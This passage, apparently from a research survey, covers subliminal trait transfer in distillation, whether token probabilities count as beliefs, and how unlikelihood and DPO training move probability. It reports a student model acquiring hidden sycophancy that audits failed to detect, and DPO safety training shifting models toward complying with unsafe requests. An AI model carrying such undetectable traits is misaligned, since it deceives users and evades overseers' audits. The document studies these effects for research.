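Madl's explanation fits Madl's own experiment best, because "eight" is obviously related to "seven", while the number lists in the owl experiment contain nothing obviously related to "owl". Amir Zur and collaborators had earlier proposed that accidental overlap in the unembedding matrix ties "owl" to particular numbers, such as 087. According to Blank and colleagues, a later study by Simon Schrodi and collaborators found that the trait still transfers when training uses only tokens without such ties. Madl found that overlap did transfer a preference for a digit through number lists, but the favoured digit's probability reached only 0.017, and Madl does not claim that overlap is the main route there.

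A preference for a single token passed from Pythia to RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model with the same vocabulary, as strongly as it passed to another copy of Pythia, so this transfer didn't depend on shared starting weights. Madl attributes this to separately trained models placing related words near one another in similar ways, so that the same neighbours carry the trait in both. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a student moves towards its teacher when they share starting weights but doesn't rule out transfer when they don't.

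Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal in number lists comes from accidental connections specific to a particular model. They reasoned that random noise in the weights should strengthen a signal of this kind but weaken one that came from learned associations. They added noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the finding that most number lists do not affect other models. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because noise could make a model more sensitive to the effect without being its usual cause.

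Nief and colleagues dispute how general the effect is. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In Nief and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given that prompt and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The base model's rate was 8.9%.

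Calling the effect an artifact is probably too strong. The digit classifiers show it without LoRA, and Morgulis and Hewitt obtained it in language models while training all the weights, with a teacher steered by a specially trained vector instead of a prompt. They also cite a finding that transfer occurs at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data suit that rank. But Nief and colleagues' results show that the effect is fragile with prompted teachers, and that a student may seem unaffected only because the test used the wrong prompt.

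### Checking distillation data by reading it

Developers often filter a teacher's outputs before training a student on them. Subliminal learning shows that a data set that looks clean can still pass on an unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait by inspecting many examples by hand, asking language models to classify them, and giving a model examples in its prompt, but none of these methods worked reliably.

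Word filters have a similar weakness when the trait is a preference for a word. Madl excluded every single-token term on a public blocklist of offensive terms from the loss. Five offensive tokens that the teacher favoured still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as probable in the student, because most of their neighbours were not on the list.

Looking inside the model helps only a little. Hadley and Gultepe ran the unmodified base model on number lists and found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal in its activations. The gradients of the loss on these lists did point towards the right animal when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but not when it came from a system prompt. Even the successful cases required a list of candidate animals, which someone looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have.

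Knowing which model wrote the data is therefore more useful than reading it. A teacher built on a different base model is less likely to pass on a trait, but Madl's RedPajama result shows that it still can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites evidence of transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. However, Sztyber-Betley calls the effect weak and says that not every paragraph of AI-written text carries a hidden message.

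Developers can also examine the student after training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. Audits that use log-probabilities can find a favoured token. Traits that appear only in certain situations are harder to catch. Madl trained a student on a teacher that agreed with users' false claims, but left words of agreement and correction out of the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and 59% when the loss also left out those words' neighbours. None of the four audits Madl tried detected it reliably.

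## Whether probabilities on wrong answers are beliefs

Madl's student model gave "seven" a probability of about one half on neutral prompts, although it had seen no evidence that "seven" was the right answer to anything. A probability that can rise without such evidence is not obviously a belief. The 0.005 on "vinegar" in the bleach example could be a forecast of text, a disposition to say something, or a credence, meaning a degree of confidence that a proposition is true.

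The first two readings are fairly easy to defend. A base model has had only pretraining, the first stage of training. It does forecast text, although Izzo's comparison with actual counts showed that it sometimes does so poorly. The disposition reading is true almost by definition once the sampling settings are fixed.

Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate this second reading. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for the probability of an event several times after each one. About half of the variation in the replies came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning lead to answer A and half to answer B, and each makes its own conclusion 99% probable. The token probabilities in any one run would then put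 1% on the other answer, although the model gives that answer half the time.

A credence has to meet stricter conditions. It should tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones, depend on the claim rather than its wording, and help explain what the model does.

### Calibration of the first choice and of the rest

The strongest evidence that a model's probabilities are degrees of belief is calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the model is right. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers by probability, measure the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

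OpenAI published the best-known calibration figures in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the base model had a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, it rose to 0.074. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are in general reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are also calibrated on open questions when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning, as long as they don't write out their reasoning before answering.

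A model can be well calibrated on its first choice even if its probabilities for the other options are far off. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and assigns the same four probabilities every time.

| Option | Model's probability | Share of questions on which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.20 |

This model has perfect confidence calibration, which concerns only the top answer. But it gives option D a tenth of the probability it should have, and option B ten times too much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines the stricter standard, full calibration, as

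E[y − c | c] = 0

where c is the model's whole list of probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. In words, whenever the model produces a particular list, each answer on it must be right as often as the list indicates.

Some recent papers measure calibration for more than the top answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calculates calibration error for the top-ranked answer and again for all the answers a model proposes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds a class-wise error, which checks each option separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 figures also include the probabilities of all four options, so they are some evidence that a base model assigns sensible probabilities to wrong answers.

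None of these measures is sensitive to very small probabilities. Suppose a model gives each answer in a group a probability of 0.005, but only 0.05% of them are right. The probabilities are ten times too high, yet the gap is 0.0045, which is smaller than GPT-4's average error before post-training. Detecting the error would also take a lot of data. If the probabilities were accurate, about five in 1,000 such answers would be right, but here there would usually be one or none. The calibration evidence therefore mostly concerns answers with a substantial probability and has little bearing on unlikely ones like "vinegar".

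Calibration doesn't prove that a model has credences, either. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The ranking of wrong answers is similarly weak evidence. It contains information about resemblance, as the student that recognised unseen 3s showed, but ordinary classifiers did not reproduce the uncertainty in human labels.

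### One claim, many wordings

When several wordings of one answer share its probability, a model can seem to prefer a worse answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Suppose a model gives "bathtub" 0.40, "a bathtub" 0.20, "puddle" 0.02 and "whirlpool bath" 0.01. It gives 0.61 to some kind of bath, but someone comparing only the listed options would conclude that it prefers the puddle.

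Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This keeps an answer from scoring low merely because its wording is unusual. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test, so it doesn't reliably recover a model's real ranking.

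*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings cannot change the winner. The probability outside the listed options must be smaller than the gap between the top two. If the options together hold 0.95 and the leader is ahead by 0.20, the remaining 0.05 is too small to change the winner. The bath example fails this condition because nearly all the probability lies outside the options and the gap is 0.01. Lettered options largely avoid the problem because "B" has few synonyms. Good calibration on lettered tests may therefore not carry over to free text.

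Adding up synonyms still doesn't turn token probabilities into credences. Keeling and Street consider three rules for reading a credence from a model's answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?" and the model gives these probabilities:

| First word of the answer | Total probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.03 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.88 |
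| "Possibly" | 0.06 |
| Unrelated words | 0.02 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.03, as the credence that the mixture is safe. Keeling and Street reject it because it ignores "Sure". The second rule adds the probabilities of equivalent answers and gets 0.04, but then the credences for and against add up to only 0.92. The third rule divides by that total and gets 0.043. It discards "Possibly" along with the unrelated words, although "Possibly" expresses an attitude to the question. If half of the probability of "Possibly" counted as a yes, the credence would be 0.071, more than twice the first figure. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose such a weight. The choice matters most for claims the model mostly rejects, where hedged answers can have more probability than affirmative ones.

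They add that a model can give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and no rule of this kind explains which wording should count. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that the model assigns probabilities to phrases, so someone must specify how phrases map to states of the world before those probabilities can be about anything but language.

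Another approach is to keep the wording fixed and change the context. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compares a statement's log-probability after "The following statement is true:" with its log-probability after "The following statement is false:". An unusual phrase is unusual in both contexts, so its rarity largely cancels out. The remaining difference could still be a forecast of which statements people call true, rather than a belief.

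### Mistaken writers and trained assistants

Even a perfect forecast of text would reproduce people's errors and habits. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. They also discuss a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that matched those answers would give "flat" a probability of 0.10 and would say with full confidence that the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. That probability is right as a forecast of what a random respondent says, but it is far too high as a credence about the Earth for a model that has also learned from the scientific evidence.

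The probability of 0.005 on "vinegar" may likewise reflect only how often people give the dangerous advice, regardless of how much the model has learned about chlorine. Starting the prompt with "A chemist writes:" would presumably lower the probability without adding any information about bleach.

Because post-training rewards good answers, the ideal becomes putting all the probability on the most likely one, as in the coin example. Suppose a base model gives A 0.70 and B 0.20, and the assistant trained from it gives them 0.98 and 0.01. B's probability can fall this far even if the training included no evidence against B. On Wagner and Abend's account, neither 0.98 nor 0.01 is a credence.

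Their argument explains why post-training should sharpen the distribution, but some of the miscalibration seems to depend on how an answer is presented. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks whether tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only in the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The same model can therefore assign different probabilities to the same claim, even when the evidence for it is the same.

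*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. That share would also rise if tuning merely made the answers to each wording more uniform, so the result doesn't prove that wording had a larger effect on the chat model.

### Information the answer does not depend on

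Some of an answer's probability can come from token entanglement, the overlap that raised "seven" in Madl's student, rather than from evidence for the answer. The logits can also contain information unrelated to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave three open vision-language models computer-generated images of scenes with three to ten objects. They asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word" and recorded the logits for the first token of the reply. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on weighted sums, to predict features of the scene from those logits. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

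| What the probe received | Object's colour (% correct) | Object's size (% correct) | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as the model has layers (30–40) | 84 | 73 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 85 | 87 | 0.84 |
| Best internal layer | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |

The colour result is partly due to the questions, which often named a colour. But the probes also recovered features of the object that the question didn't mention, though less accurately than those it did. When a question about a photograph concerned something else, a probe on several hundred logits correctly identified whether a person was present 92% of the time. Commercial interfaces often reveal only the 20 highest logits for each answer. With only those logits, the colour probe's accuracy fell to between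 37% and 48%, still well above chance.

Most of this information was in the logits of tokens that would have been useless as replies, and little of it was in the logits of "yes" and "no". All the logits are computed from the same hidden state, so anything that state encodes about the scene can affect the logits of irrelevant tokens too.

That does not make those logits beliefs about the scene. A probe learns from labelled examples which combination of logits goes with a large sphere, and its accuracy levelled off only after about 5,000 examples. The probe therefore supplies the connection to size, which no single token's probability expresses. The model may not use the information, either. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the irrelevant features did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no", and that probing shows only that information is available. To test whether a model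 uses it, a researcher would have to alter the internal record of the sphere's size and see whether answers that depend on size change.

### Philosophical criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
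- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein apply these conditions to internal activations, and their results show why accuracy isn't enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

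Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless reject Shanahan's argument that a bare model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth because doing so was useful. A model trained to predict text could track it for the same reason. Keeling and Street grant that this is plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts truth better than chance shows that the model holds some information about truth, but the state the probe detects may not be a belief. If a model's desires happened to correlate with what is true, a probe could predict truth from those too.

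Output probabilities on wrong answers do poorly on the fourth condition. Once the system has drawn a token, the model continues from that token and its stored internal activations. It doesn't use the 0.005 on "vinegar" again, though that probability could be a trace of a belief that influenced the logits.

The evidence on coherence better supports treating these probabilities as beliefs, particularly for capable models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely when updating their probabilities on new evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the measured probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

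*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance that an unlabelled cleaner is acidic at 50%, and the chance that mixing it with bleach releases gas at 80% if it is acidic and 10% if it is not. To be coherent, the model must put the overall chance of gas at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was a sign that the model's judgement was also wrong.

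Some philosophers deny that belief requires any particular internal state. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models, partly because models have so few ways to act. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment tests directly whether it does. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, including bets at stated odds.

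For each case they inferred a single number z, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

with β positive, so that a higher z always makes the action more likely. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice appeared as a bet rather than as a rule about costs.

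This is good evidence that something like a credence organises a capable model's judgements, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. The experiment measured probabilities that the models stated in words, not those the softmax gave to unchosen tokens. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Keeling and Street's objection that any single report is partly the result of a random draw therefore seems to matter less for these models than it might have in 2024.

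### What "belief" can mean here

The evidence supports using "degree of belief" as a summary of a capable model that predicts the probabilities it states and the decisions it makes. It doesn't support treating the probability of an individual unchosen token as a degree of belief. Token probabilities come closest to degrees of belief when a base model answers multiple-choice questions by letter, where each letter stands for one claim and the probabilities are roughly calibrated. The connection is weak or untested for free text, assistant models and very unlikely answers.

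For most safety questions, it is enough to treat a model's probabilities as dispositions to give certain answers, without deciding whether they are also beliefs. A system that recommends mixing vinegar with bleach in one of 200 answers is dangerous even if it would say, when asked, that the mixture is poisonous. Asking the model about bleach could therefore miss the danger, and training that removes the bad advice need not change what the model has learned about the chemistry.

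## Pushing wrong answers down, and where the probability goes

Ordinary cross-entropy training lowers the probability of "vinegar" only as a by-product of raising the probability of "water". A developer can also train against "vinegar" directly. Because the probabilities must sum to one, any probability removed from "vinegar" goes to other answers, which are not always better.

### The unlikelihood loss

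Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss for this purpose. For an unwanted token c with probability p_c, the unlikelihood loss is

loss = −ln(1 − p_c)

It is close to zero when p_c is small and grows without limit as p_c approaches 1. If the logit of c rises by a tiny amount, p_c rises by p_c(1 − p_c) times that amount. If the logit of another token j rises instead, p_c falls by p_j p_c times that amount. The slope of the loss with respect to p_c is 1/(1 − p_c), and multiplying by it gives the slopes with respect to the logits:

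p_c for the unwanted token

−p_j p_c / (1 − p_c) for every other token j

Training moves each logit against its slope, which pushes the unwanted token down and every other token up in proportion to its current probability. In the bleach example, the push is 0.005 down on "vinegar", 0.0045 up on "water" and 0.0003 up on "ice".

The upward pushes add up to p_c, so the total size of all the pushes is 2p_c. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) proves the same for a group of unwanted tokens, with their total probability in place of p_c. The loss therefore has less effect on the model as the unwanted probability falls, and almost none when that probability is one in a million.

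A cruder method, gradient ascent, treats "vinegar" as the target and trains the model to increase the cross-entropy loss −ln p_c. The downward push on the unwanted logit is 1 − p_c, and the upward push on every other logit j is p_j. For "vinegar" the downward push is 0.995, 199 times as strong as under the unlikelihood loss, and it gets slightly stronger as the probability falls. Because −ln p_c has no upper limit, the training has no natural stopping point.

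The two methods push in the same direction, because each unlikelihood push is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by p_c/(1 − p_c). In very small steps, both would move the five probabilities along the same path, differing only in speed. The unlikelihood loss slows down as the probability of "vinegar" falls.

### Repetition and contradiction

Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. One of their models, continuing a sentence about a song in several languages, ended up repeating "Portuguese". They trained models on Wikipedia articles, gave them 50 words of an article and let them write 100 more. One training method penalised any word that had already appeared in the text, unless it was the correct next word. Another had the model write continuations and penalised the words in any repeated phrase. Both kept ordinary cross-entropy alongside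 the new loss.

The table shows what share of the four-word sequences in the continuations were duplicates. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step and returns one of the most probable.

| Training | Greedy decoding (%) | Beam search (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Penalty on earlier words | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Penalty on repeated phrases | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
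| Both penalties | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

The penalty on repeated phrases needed only 1,500 updates to an already trained model, and perplexity hardly changed. Like the two bleach models with equal loss, the models before and after these updates predict text about equally well but give very different probabilities to particular mistakes.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, fine-tuned a dialogue model on pairs of sentences, using cross-entropy when the second sentence was compatible with the first and the unlikelihood loss when it contradicted the first. A lower perplexity means a more probable sentence. Before this training, contradictions had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral sentences, perhaps because contradictions share many words with the sentence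 they contradict. After training, contradictions averaged 248.9 and neutral sentences 39.4. The neutral sentence was more probable than the contradiction in 78% of comparisons, up from 18%.

The improvement was smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. It also depended on the wording. When a speaker mentioned 12 years in real estate, the perplexity of a near-copy that said fifteen years rose from 3.1 to 17.6, so it was still fairly probable.

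These models are tiny by current standards. Zhang's 2026 experiments suggest that ordinary cross-entropy training can quickly make the unlikelihood loss redundant. Zhang fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters to translate sentences into a formal notation. A program identified next tokens that would break the notation's rules, and the unlikelihood loss penalised any of them that were among the model's 32 most probable tokens. With 600 training sentences, cross-entropy alone cut the total probability of these forbidden tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. Their total probability ended at 0.05–0.09%, compared with about 0.04% when Zhang added the unlikelihood loss.

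The extra loss sped up learning. After a tenth of the training, it raised the quality score by 3.6 to 11.0 points, depending on the amount of data. By the end, the gain with 600 sentences averaged 0.74 points over five runs, with individual runs ranging from −4.15 to +5.01. Forbidden tokens never occur in Zhang's training data, so cross-entropy always lowers their probability. A harmful answer that occurs in the training text is harder to suppress, because cross-entropy keeps some probability on it.

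### One step against "vinegar"

Suppose training could adjust the five logits in the bleach example directly and took one step of gradient ascent against "vinegar", with a step size of 1. The logit of "vinegar" falls by 0.995, and the others rise by 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.015. The table compares the result with lowering only the logit of "vinegar", by 1.84, which gives "vinegar" the same probability.

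| Next token | Before | Only the "vinegar" logit lowered | Full gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.9000 | 0.9038 | 0.9563 |
| ice | 0.0600 | 0.0603 | 0.0275 |
| sand | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0088 |
| gravel | 0.0150 | 0.0151 | 0.0066 |
| vinegar | 0.0050 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

Lowering one logit preserves the ratios among the other tokens. Each token's probability rises by about 0.4% of its previous value, and "ice" remains three times as probable as "sand". The full gradient step more than halves the probability of every harmless wrong answer. "Vinegar" loses 0.004, the other three wrong answers lose a total of 0.052, and "water" gains all the lost probability. An unlikelihood step of the same size would barely change the probabilities, lowering "vinegar" from 0.00500 to 0.00495.

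This outcome is fine when the top answer is correct. But if the model's top answer were "ammonia", which also produces a poisonous gas with bleach, the same step against "vinegar" would make the model more likely to recommend ammonia.

A simple rule shows which tokens gain. The change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by their probabilities. For a small step against c, another token j therefore gains only if

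p_j > S − p_c(1 − p_c)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens except c. In the example S is 0.814 and the right-hand side is 0.809, so only "water" gains.

### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this pattern the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work with Danica Sutherland. Ren analyses a single-token answer in a model with a fixed hidden state, where training adjusts only the unembedding matrix. In this setting, a step of gradient ascent always lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most probable other token. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability if they were already improbable.

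The squeeze is stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked, which makes S larger, and when the penalised token is already rare, which makes p_c(1 − p_c) smaller. A well-trained model often meets both conditions when developers train it against an answer it would hardly ever give.

Ren looked for the effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's increases relative to the same difference in a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.

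DPO has a brake, but a different one from the unlikelihood loss. It multiplies the gradients of both answers by

β(1 − a), where a = σ(β × growth in the gap)

Here β is a constant, the gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The factor shrinks as the gap grows, but it does not depend on how improbable the rejected answer is. At the start of training, it is β/2 for every pair, even if the rejected answer has a probability of one in a billion. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to these very improbable rejected answers, whose gradient DPO often fails to reduce enough.

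Ren trained six open models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, first on preferred answers alone and then with DPO. Ren tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. As DPO continued, nearly all of these probabilities fell, including those of the preferred answers and of random strings of words that no example had penalised.

To find where the probability went, Ren took the most probable next token at each position of the preferred answer. The probability of these top tokens rose steadily, which shows that the distributions were becoming more peaked. The top tokens don't form a text that the model would write, since each one follows the preferred answer and not the previous top token. Ren suggests that this peaking is why models often repeat phrases after too much DPO. If so, training against bad answers can cause the repetition that the unlikelihood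 loss was designed to prevent.

Ren's remedy is to train on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts penalizing them. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model at first won only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as judge. Ren acknowledges that the remedy is risky for safety training, where the rejected answers may be dangerous, and suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

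### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". DPO allows it because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the preferred answer goes from twice as probable as the rejected one to ten times as probable, and the loss improves. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.70 to 0.89.

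We should expect some displacement. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument for this based on KL divergence. If we draw answers from the original model and average ln(new probability/old probability), the result is minus the KL divergence between the two models, which can't be positive. So any training that changes the model's probabilities lowers the average log probability of the answers it used to give. The preferred answers could still become more probable, because they are a selection from those samples.

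Displacement can also be harmless. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts that ask for a one-word reply to a statement. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

The results were worse when the two answers had similar meanings. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability towards "No" and "Never". Each of these runs used only one prompt, so conflicts between training examples can't be the cause.

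The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals were preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model, trained to score answers, chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama. Although the training was meant only to make the models refuse, it moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

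Razin and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the internal representations of the two answers. For a pair of single tokens, training moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding row minus the rejected token's row. Suppose the rows are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", so that the first number measures how negative a word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 0). Moving the hidden state by that amount changes the logits as follows:

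| Token | Role | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No | preferred | −2 |
| Never | rejected | −3 |
| Yes | neither | +2 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, as DPO requires, but "Yes" is the only one of the three to rise. Training also adjusts the rows, which raises the logit of "No". When the preferred and rejected rows overlap strongly, that increase may not offset the effect of the hidden state's movement.

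For longer answers, the overlap between the hidden states matters too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states at each position of the preferred answer and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define a score,

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a preference pair is higher when the model represents its two answers more similarly. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, preferred answers lost more probability the higher their group's score, while those in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

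The score can also be used to filter training data, which takes only one pass of the model over the data. When Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose. Adding cross-entropy on the preferred answers to the loss also kept refusal rates from dropping, but raised them less. The filter has to discard most of the data, because refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

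### Where the two explanations disagree

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. In DPO on a single-token pair, the gradient that raises the preferred token also lowers every logit j by p_j, and the gradient that lowers the rejected token also raises every logit j by p_j. These parts cancel, leaving a rise in the preferred logit and an equal fall in the rejected one. If the hidden state is fixed, as in Ren's analysis, the preferred token's probability must rise.

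Ren accepts this for single tokens but replies that longer answers differ. Two answers share a context only until their first different token. After that, their gradients act on different distributions and no longer cancel, so squeezing can build up over a long text and across many examples. In a small simulation with 16 tokens, training towards random sequences flattened the model's distributions, while training on random preferred and rejected sequences together made them more peaked. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also relies on the fixed-hidden-state model and notes that several of the effects the model predicts occur in real fine-tuning.

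That reply leaves the single-token results unexplained. In OLMo-1B, "No" started with an average probability of 0.85, so in most runs it was the most probable token and squeezing should have raised its probability. Its fall to 0.01 is strong evidence that changes in the hidden state matter. But Razin and colleagues can't say in general which long answers gain probability when the preferred one loses it, while Ren's measurements show that the model's top tokens gain probability. Both mechanisms probably operate in ordinary DPO, but neither study measures how much each contributes.

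### Training on errors alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training a model only on its mistakes can preserve the variety of its answers, so penalties don't always concentrate probability on the top answer. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions to each and checking the answers automatically. One version of the training reinforced only correct solutions, and another penalised only incorrect ones.

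The measure of success was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Reinforcing correct solutions made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate on a single attempt, but beyond eight attempts it did worse than before this training. Penalising errors improved its results from one attempt up to 256, and often matched methods that use both correct and incorrect solutions. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, reached 94.0% on a single attempt after training on errors alone, close to the 94.5% it scores with reasoning switched on.

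The entropy of the outputs fits these results. It dropped quickly when training reinforced correct solutions and stayed near its original level when training penalised errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty moves probability to other answers according to how likely the model already was to produce them.

### When penalties squeeze and when they spread

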